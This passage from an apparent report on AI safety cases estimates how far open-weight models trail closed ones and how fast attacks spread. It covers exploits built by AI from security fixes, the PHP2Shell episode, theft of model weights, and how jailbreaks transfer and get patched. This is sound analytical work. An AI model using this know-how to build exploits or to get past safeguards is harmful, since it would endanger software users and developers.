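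Yet Shaw found that the arrival date accounted for only 3–17% of the uncertainty in the cost of delay, while the value of the data and the rate at which new data appear accounted for 73–91%. This is consistent with the table above, because Shaw was asking how much each year of delay costs. Estimates of what a breach would cost ranged from $10,000 to $100 million, while the optimistic and pessimistic median arrival dates were only 10.2 and 14.8 years away. For AI, too, the possible damage probably matters most when a company is deciding which system to protect first, while the arrival date matters more when it is deciding whether a particular repair is fast enough.

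The calculation also depends on the chance of losing the secret in some other way. Shaw reduces the quantum risk for data that an ordinary attacker is likely to steal first, to avoid counting the same loss twice. If an AI company has a 10% chance each year that an employee leaks a secret, the chance of a leak within three years is 27%, however long its capability lead is.

### Shared errors and sudden jumps

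If six new kinds of attack appear in a year, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of reaching outsiders before the company's repair, the chance of at least one failure is about 8%. But the six chances are not independent, because they all rest on the same estimate of the delay. If the true median delay is three months, the chance of a failure within the year is about 75%. If the company assigns a 20% probability to the three-month median and 80% to its original estimate, its overall risk is about 22%. About 70% of that risk comes from the possibility that the original estimate is wrong.

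Shared weaknesses also reduce the value of layered protection. Gupta and Rana consider a connection protected by two encryption schemes, one conventional and one quantum-resistant, where an attacker must break both to read the traffic. They assume a 5% chance that the conventional scheme fails within five years and a 3% chance that the quantum-resistant one does. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.15%, a twentyfold improvement on the quantum-resistant scheme alone. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is 3%, and the conventional scheme adds nothing. An AI developer who trains two classifiers on the same examples and checks them with the same red team should expect a result between these extremes, so multiplying the failure rates would understate the risk.

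The calculations so far also assume that attackers improve fairly steadily. AI itself could make their progress less steady by speeding up research. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) models this for quantum computing. If one part of the technology still has to improve by a factor F, normally improves at a rate r, and AI multiplies that rate by A, the time it needs is

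τ = ln(F) / (A × r)

The slowest necessary part sets the arrival date. If an attacker needs a better model, which would take 12 months, and more hardware, which would take eight, doubling the speed of progress on the model brings the arrival forward by only four months, because the hardware still takes eight. The study concludes that any chance of arrival within the period of secrecy makes it rational to switch immediately. This is too strong, since a very small chance may not justify an expensive switch, but it is a useful warning against planning around the most likely date.

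Outsiders can also gain the ability they need in a sudden jump. A thief can copy a model's weights, a company can release a strong open-weight model, or someone can have the kind of insight that Lenstra and Verheul feared. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a jump each month. The risk for the two-month repair rises from 1.4% to 5.3%, and the longest repair time compatible with a 5% risk falls from 2.6 months to 1.9. Most of the risk then comes from jumps, so better forecasts of ordinary progress would hardly help. For the secret that must last three years, jumps alone give a 52% chance of failure.

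## How many months behind the frontier are outside actors?

The six-month median delay in those calculations was an illustration. Real delays are easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them. These models also matter a great deal for safety arguments, because all four classes of adversary can use them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly found that the best open-weight models were two to ten months behind the best closed ones. The range is wide partly because the researchers used different tests and different rules for deciding when one model had caught up with another.

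### Lag in general ability

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. Individual lags varied much more than this interval. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

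Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different method. For each day since January 1, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 index points. This rule favors the open-weight model, which counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

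The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, arrived at eight months for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, also in May 2026. It treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimated the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

This has the same form as the Elo formula, and CAISI reports the results on a similar scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's.

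DeepSeek's own results, by contrast, put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and V4 Pro did worst on those that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 96% on one mathematics contest, close to GPT-5.5's 99%, but only 44% on an unpublished software test on which GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same split. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions or tune their models to the tests, in which case the lag on real work could be even longer. But the private figure may also be too high. Testers often run open-weight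 models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes degrade the models' performance, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics benchmarks.

The most recent estimates of the lag are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 because nobody released a better open-weight model in the meantime.

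Any lag is therefore shortest on the day of a release, which is also when it gets the most attention. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3, which had beaten two leading American models in a test of front-end coding. K3.1 Pro followed a similar pattern on another Artificial Analysis index. In October it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). By early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

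For five well-known open-weight models, Raschka gives these lags on the day the weights came out:

| Model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The assistant in the first section needs a lead of about four months if its developer tests it quarterly. Three of these five models matched a closed model in less time than that.

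All of these measurements show how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. A safety argument depends on how long outsiders will take to match a model released today. Nobody can measure that until it happens, so a developer has to assume that future delays will resemble past ones.

### Converting index points into months

According to Epoch's figures from September 2026, the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap from May corresponds to

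8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch measured a lag of four months. Most of the difference comes from the generous catch-up rule, since the stricter one gives six months. Uneven progress could easily explain the rest, because the best score rises in steps when companies release models, and a yearly average smooths these out. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 eight and a half months apart, and their scores also differ by about 8 points.

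A developer making a safety argument should probably plan with the shorter figure, because a model that is statistically hard to tell apart from the defender's may serve an attacker just as well as one that is certainly as good.

The rate used to convert points into months also has to come from the same index and period as the gap. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October 2026, while the best closed models scored 171. Closed models had risen from 157 to 171 in about seven months, or 24 points a year, which makes the 11-point gap about five and a half months. At 14 points a year, the same gap would be more than nine months.

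### Lag in hacking ability

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a slightly longer lag on the cybersecurity index than this conversion suggests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3's score fell between those of GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April, but warn that some of the scores behind the estimate rest on only a few tests. The lag also depends on the date of the comparison. In mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the same comparison would have given a lag of about four to five months.

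*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with some technical background to those for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as closed models released four months earlier.

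AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. The main one has about 20 computers, and taking it over takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its task results because it has far fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, so the results show what a model can do against an easy target.

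Measuring the lag in months leaves out the price of running each model. One full run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. But as the Elo comparison showed, many attempts can offset weaker ability.

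More computing power per attempt can also make up for a lag. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how many hours a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by the same 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. But when Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens per task rather than two million, the length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals ten months of progress at the measured rate. If open-weight models respond in the same way, an attacker who uses five times as many tokens could more than cancel the lag, at least against a defender who doesn't also use more.

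Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap less than its general scores suggested. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), it reached step 17 of 32 on the simulated network on average, up from step 11 for GLM-5.2, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a test of 41 browser flaws, the best models achieved the most serious kind of break-in 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

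Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest models. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

It is unclear whether the lag in hacking is still shrinking. AISI measured the narrower gap before open-weight models had time to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. By mid-October, six months after they appeared, no open-weight model had matched either of them on Epoch's index.

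### What the figures measure

| Measurement | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months | General index scores, averaged since 2023; a statistical tie counts as catching up |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule | The same index, averaged over January to May 2026 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months | One model's results in five fields, including unpublished tests |
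| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months (public tests), 8–10 (private) | The first closed and first open-weight model to pass each score |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Combined scores on hacking benchmarks |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 a month later | General index scores of the best open-weight model |

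The estimated lag depends on the subject tested as well as the method. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like a closed model from December 2025 overall but like one from February 2026 in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The direction of change also depends on the subject. The forum analysis found that the general gap had been growing since January 2025, while AISI saw the hacking gap narrow over roughly the same period.

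A safety case should therefore use a lag measured on the ability that would threaten it. A developer worried about automated hacking can use the cyber figures. Nobody has published a comparable series for finding jailbreaks or misleading human judges, so a developer worried about those attacks has to use a general figure and allow for a large margin of error.

### How capability spreads

Outsiders can catch up by training their own models, by learning from closed models' outputs, by using what others publish, or by stealing. These routes differ greatly in speed, and a developer can slow only some of them.

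Better training methods make it cheaper to reach any given level of capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that developers who were already spending heavily get a better model for the same money, which lets them discover new capabilities first. Cheaper training therefore spreads dangerous capabilities to outsiders without necessarily closing the gap between them and the leaders.

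*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $17 million in a year, which a rival company could probably pay. A criminal group with $1 million would have to wait more than two and a half years, and an amateur with $1,000 would have to wait more than six years. Small outsiders are therefore unlikely to catch up by training models from scratch, and their lag depends mostly on what larger organizations release.

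In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Kaplan is right, a follower who knows the methods needs less hardware than outsiders had assumed. The methods then make up a larger part of the lead, and an employee can take some of them to a rival.

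Epoch's data suggest that a follower may need far less computing power than the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, with an estimated one-eleventh of the training computation. If training efficiency improves sixfold per year, that would explain only a factor of about 2.3 of the elevenfold difference. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and may be too high, and Moonshot may also have had unusually efficient methods or learned from other companies' models.

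Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, usually leaves some lag because a company needs access to the stronger model before it can start, and then has to collect the answers, train and test. It also works best for abilities that show up in those answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that Kimi K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. This is plausible because closed models' safeguards block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves fewer such answers to copy. But the results are weak evidence, since they would look the same if Moonshot had put less work into hacking.

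Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can build on them and skip the most expensive part of training. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai released the two models about two months apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro is likewise a post-trained version of Kimi K3. An outsider with enough skill and hardware could try to improve a downloaded model in the same way without any public announcement.

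Running the largest models still takes expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A novice with one good computer may therefore be several months further behind than a criminal group that rents servers. The novice can rent servers too, but the hosting company may then notice what the model is doing.

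Stealing a copy of a model cuts the developer's lead over the thief to almost nothing, however many months the thief would have needed to catch up another way. A model with 3 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a portable drive. If the model is unreleased, the thief gets it before the developer's customers do.

RAND defines five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. The first is enough to stop amateurs, and the second is enough to stop professionals who attack opportunistically. The third should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fourth should stop standard operations by leading state cyber units. Only the fifth should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would probably need government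 help to do so.

How long a company's lead lasts depends on how well it protects its model weights. A company at the third security level that is six months ahead can claim that lead against a criminal group, but not against a state that badly wants its model, because the state may steal the weights at any time during those months. A safety case that names a state as its adversary therefore has to establish the company's security level before it can use any of the lags in this section.

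### Unreleased models and closer rivals

Public comparisons can understate a lead because companies do not always release their best models. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may be too low. The other is that open-weight models do worse on private tests. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners 13 days before the public release, and other companies may hold models back for longer. If a company finishes a model two months before releasing it and outsiders match it four months after release, the company's real lead is six months.

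Those extra months help a safety argument only if the company uses the stronger, unreleased model for defense, for example to look for flaws in the model that customers are already using.

Open-weight developers also have their models before everyone else does. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services about 12 days before publishing the weights, so Moonshot itself was at most 52 days behind the frontier, while downloaders were 64 days behind. Its private model may also be more dangerous than the public one. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. Moonshot presumably still has the original version, and tests of the public weights reveal little about what the original can do.

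The leading American companies are even closer to one another. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. That three-point gap is about two and a half months of progress at the long-run rate. Because their models were tied, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have made a safety argument that required its nearest rival to be months behind.

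Public comparisons of models don't reflect the access that states can have. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the British and American institutes ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. These two governments had permission and were testing for safety, but the example shows that a state with authority over a developer, or a good relationship with one, can get access to frontier models that ordinary customers don't get. The lead over such a state is close to zero, even if it steals nothing.

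| Adversary | Plausible lag behind the best released models | Main reason it could be shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Several months to a year | Rented servers, or a jailbroken closed model |
| Criminal group | 2 to 10 months | A strong open-weight release |
| Rival company | 0 to 3 months at the frontier, more for others | Distillation, hiring, or its own unreleased models |
| State | Possibly none | Theft, or access through a developer |

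These ranges are judgments based on the measurements above, and the last two rows have the least evidence behind them.

### Will cheaper models keep catching up?

The lags so far come from a period in which open-weight developers also kept increasing their spending, so they don't show whether outsiders on a small, fixed budget could keep up. An earlier paper argued that they would, because everyone benefits from better hardware and methods and extra spending brings diminishing gains. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, shows that the answer depends on how one measures ability.

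On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test that stops at 100%, the follower must eventually catch up because the leader can't improve past the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the computation used in training. That function is almost flat, so most unlimited measures of interest grow faster and leave a permanent gap.

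The same tests can give both results. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if ε is the share of tasks a model gets wrong, then approximately

log(1/ε) = α log C − constant

The left-hand side of the equation counts how many times a model has cut its errors by a given factor, so unlike accuracy (1 − ε), it has no upper limit. Halving the error rate takes an estimated 90 times as much training computation.

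Suppose two developers both start with models that get 10% of tasks wrong. Better methods make each one's computation six times more effective every year, and the frontier developer also triples its spending every year, while the other never spends more:

| | Errors, fixed budget | Errors, frontier | Difference in accuracy | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.4 points | 23 months |
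| After 10 years | 0.63% | 0.12% | 0.5 points | 46 months |

The cheap model goes from making 2.3 times as many errors to making 5.4 times as many, and its lag in months doubles. A benchmark chart would still show the model catching up, because the difference in accuracy shrinks.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of the measurements in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They think it is a mistake to judge all models by a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leading models score near the maximum on an old test, it can only show others catching up.

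Which measure a safety argument should use depends on what the attacker needs. If the attacker only needs an explanation of one particular dangerous procedure, a better model elsewhere makes no difference once a cheap model can reliably give it. An attacker who has to beat a defending AI faces no such fixed threshold, because the defender keeps improving too. A developer that keeps outspending its adversaries could stay ahead in that contest for as long as it can afford to, provided that nobody steals the model.

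## How quickly do specific attacks spread once they are known?

A developer that keeps outspending its rivals may stay ahead of them in general capability, but this lead gives it little protection against an attack that somebody has already built. General capability takes months to spread because outsiders have to train a model or wait for one. A finished attack is a file or a piece of text, and anyone who gets a copy can use it with almost no money or effort, often without understanding it. The developer's safety then depends on how long the inventor keeps the attack secret and, after that, on whether the developer can fix the flaw before others exploit it.

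Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where people have been recording flaws and attacks for decades.

### How long secret flaws stay secret

A zero-day is a software flaw that outsiders know about and the software's maker does not. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, and no characteristic of a flaw predicted how long it would last. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reported that once someone had found a flaw, the median time to build a working attack was 22 days.

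The owner of a secret flaw also needs to know how likely someone else is to find it. RAND estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the figure at 12.7% across several widely used programs, including 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

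The studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND studied a private collection of flaws that skilled people had turned into working attacks, and a flaw that is easy to find may not stay secret long enough to enter such a collection. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that several people reported, in products that many researchers were searching at once. RAND's method also misses anyone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet about it, so 5.7% probably underestimates how often adversaries know about the same secret flaw.

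RAND's own figures are also hard to reconcile. If a flaw's chance of exposure stayed constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public each year, close to Herr and colleagues' result. But RAND's separate work on publicly listed flaws found average lives of only about three years, even for the longest-lived categories. Public lists leave out flaws that are still secret, which lowers the average.

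For an AI developer, the comparable secret is a jailbreak that its red team has found but nobody has fixed. If a developer keeps ten such jailbreaks secret for a year, and each has a 5.7% chance of being discovered independently in that time, there is a 44% chance that someone else finds at least one. If the chance for each is 12.7%, the overall chance rises to 74%. These estimates all predate AI that can search for flaws by itself, and such AI probably makes rediscovery more common.

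### From a stolen tool to a worldwide outbreak

EternalBlue was an attack tool for Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used for more than five years before losing control of it.

| Date | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft releases a fix for the flaw | 0 |
| April 14, 2017 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes the tool | 31 |
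| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, uses the tool to spread around the world | 59 |
| June 27, 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program, uses it as well | 105 |

On April 14, the NSA lost its years-long lead on this attack. WannaCry appeared 28 days later and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Its makers did not have to match the NSA's skill because they could download the difficult part.

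A fix had existed throughout that period. WannaCry succeeded because many organizations had not installed it, so the delay that mattered was how long defenders took to update.

### How a fix can reveal the flaw

Outsiders can often rebuild an attack without stealing anything. A security fix changes the faulty part of a program, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see where to look. Rebuilding an attack this way used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Google's security company Mandiant reported that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 days in 2021–2022 and five days in 2023.

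AI has since cut the work to hours. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 18 recent fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Claude Mythos Preview wrote its first working attack in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published these fixes a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. An attacker working at RAND's median speed of 22 days would have finished three days after that release, but Mythos Preview would have had its first attack ready more than two weeks before it.

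Mythos Preview also built eight working attacks from 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, built two attacks on Firefox and none on Windows. Xiao and colleagues point out that building the attack is only one step in a real campaign. The Firefox tests also used one component instead of the complete browser.

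An open-weight model soon did similar work against the complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3, which Barry puts six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Epoch gave the model a version of Firefox, simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla had described the relevant fixes as ordinary improvements, and GLM-5.3 identified the security fixes among them without help.

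It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. In each case it built a web page that could take a file from any visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

A thousand dollars is within the budget of RAND's amateur, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 trying. Cheap attacks based on published fixes are therefore possible against some major products but, on this evidence, not yet against all of them.

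GLM-5.3 could turn fixes into attacks, although no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview at hacking overall. A safety argument that relied on the overall lag would not have accounted for this ability.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server.

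*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the PHP Foundation, an outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. At the time, nobody knew how to use it to take over a server, and the small security team could not agree on a fix that would not break other software. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how researchers at the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, later built working attacks on the flaw, which had hardly changed in two years.

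The PHP maintainers planned to release the fix for PHP2Shell on Thursday, October 22. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the secret leaked on October 20 through an anonymous post, screenshots and then a security company's public confirmation. The team moved the release up a day, to October 21. One supplier, Chainguard, had shipped fixes to its customers before the agreed date. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) disputes that.

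Some attackers may not have needed the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the fix. The security firm OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached the firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports mass activity soon after the release, when many servers were running outdated versions.

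Website owners responded quickly. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on October 21, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the internet company Cloudflare put filters in place in the early hours of that morning.

The expected wave of break-ins did not follow. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of no real breaches and thought none of the publicly available attack code worked. At least two security firms apparently had working code but kept it private. The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes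 the attack as ravaging servers, which does not match these accounts. The reports of mass activity are easier to reconcile with them, because attempted break-ins can fail and OffSeq's decoys could record only attempts.

This helps explain why PHP2Shell did not turn into another WannaCry. The Shadow Brokers published a working tool, while the October leak mainly revealed that the flaws existed and how serious they were. Attackers still had to build the difficult part, and many sites updated or shut down in the meantime. It is unclear how much each of these contributed. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

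In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the route the first fix closed. AI developers should expect this too, since a fix that blocks one version of an attack may not block a similar one.

### Attack times and patching times

An attacker's window opens when a working attack exists and closes when the defender installs the fix.

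| Case | Time until an attack | Time for the fix to reach users |
|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue and WannaCry, 2017 | 59 days after the fix | More than 59 days for the victims |
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | Under 1 hour for the first attack, about 12 hours for eight | Median of 19 days from published fix to release |
| Firefox, GLM-5.3 | 12 to 48 hours | Up to a week between releases |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | All eight attacks ready before any device in a typical managed fleet had the update | 7 days to offer it to 90% of devices; forced restart on day 11 |
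| PHP2Shell, 2026 | First attempt 4 days before the fix | Hours for some sites; many servers were already out of date |

Mozilla has already moved its smaller updates from monthly to roughly weekly. If a fix waits up to seven days for the next release and an attack takes 12 hours to build, users are still exposed for up to six and a half days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove most of this window for open-source software. This would help less with programs like Windows, where an attacker can compare the released versions, and would not help people who install updates late.

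Firefox and managed Windows computers are among the fastest cases. Xiao and colleagues note that companies usually take many weeks or months to fix a flaw, and that factories and hospitals may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. PHP also runs inside old routers and office appliances whose owners may not know it is there. Sanabria considered these devices low-risk as long as untrusted networks could not reach them.

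In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call the slowest defenders "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes late. Weak security may have been a sensible bet for some of them, because attacking a small, unprofitable target used to cost more than it would bring in. Murphy and Stone argue that this no longer holds when AI makes each additional attack cheaper, and that attacks will also come sooner. If they are right, these organizations will have to become faster than today's best defenders are now.

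That is a forecast, and the PHP emergency counts against its most pessimistic version, since many organizations reacted within a day when the warning was prominent enough. They are unlikely to react that quickly to every fix. Mythos Preview built its eight Windows attacks from two months of routine updates, none of which caused an emergency.

Organizations that are slow to install security updates matter for AI safety because an AI developer's secrets are also stored on ordinary computers, including those of suppliers, contractors and cloud providers. An outsider who wants a model's weights can attack whichever of these computers is updated last.

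### Do attacks on AI models spread in the same way?

A jailbreak is often just text, so it is even easier to copy than a software attack. How often the copy works on another company's model varies widely. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed attacks on small open models and tried them on closed ones. The attacks succeeded in up to 88% of tests against GPT-3.5 and 54% against GPT-4, but only 2% against Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but Ehghaghi and colleagues' 15% success rate with a stand-in model suggests that attacks still transfer some of the time. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a jailbreak just because someone found it on a competitor's model.

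Developers used to be slow to block known jailbreaks. *"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared online. Five of them still worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

Repairs can be much faster if the developer prepares for them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested defenses that learn from a single example of each type of jailbreak. The best one cut the success rate of attacks similar to the examples by a factor of more than 240, but it cut the success rate of different attacks by a factor of only a little over 15. A fifteenfold reduction would lower a 30% success rate to 2%, which would still give an attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

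Developers can repair a closed model for all users at once, and the repair reveals less than a software fix does. It happens on the developer's own computers, so outsiders can't compare the old and new versions and can only test whether their attacks still work. Anyone can compare the two versions of an open-weight model.

The software industry keeps public registers of flaws, fixes and first known attacks. Current AI models seem to have no equivalent, so nobody outside the AI companies can say how long a typical jailbreak keeps working after someone shares it.

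The company in the first section allowed itself a month to repair its assistant. Suppose someone posts a working jailbreak on the first day of that month. Every novice who sees the post can use it for the next four weeks, however large the company's lead in general ability. That may be tolerable if novices still need months of work to cause harm, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. If the harm takes only a day to carry out, the company would have to block the jailbreak within hours or prevent it from working at all.

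## How long have past technological monopolies lasted?

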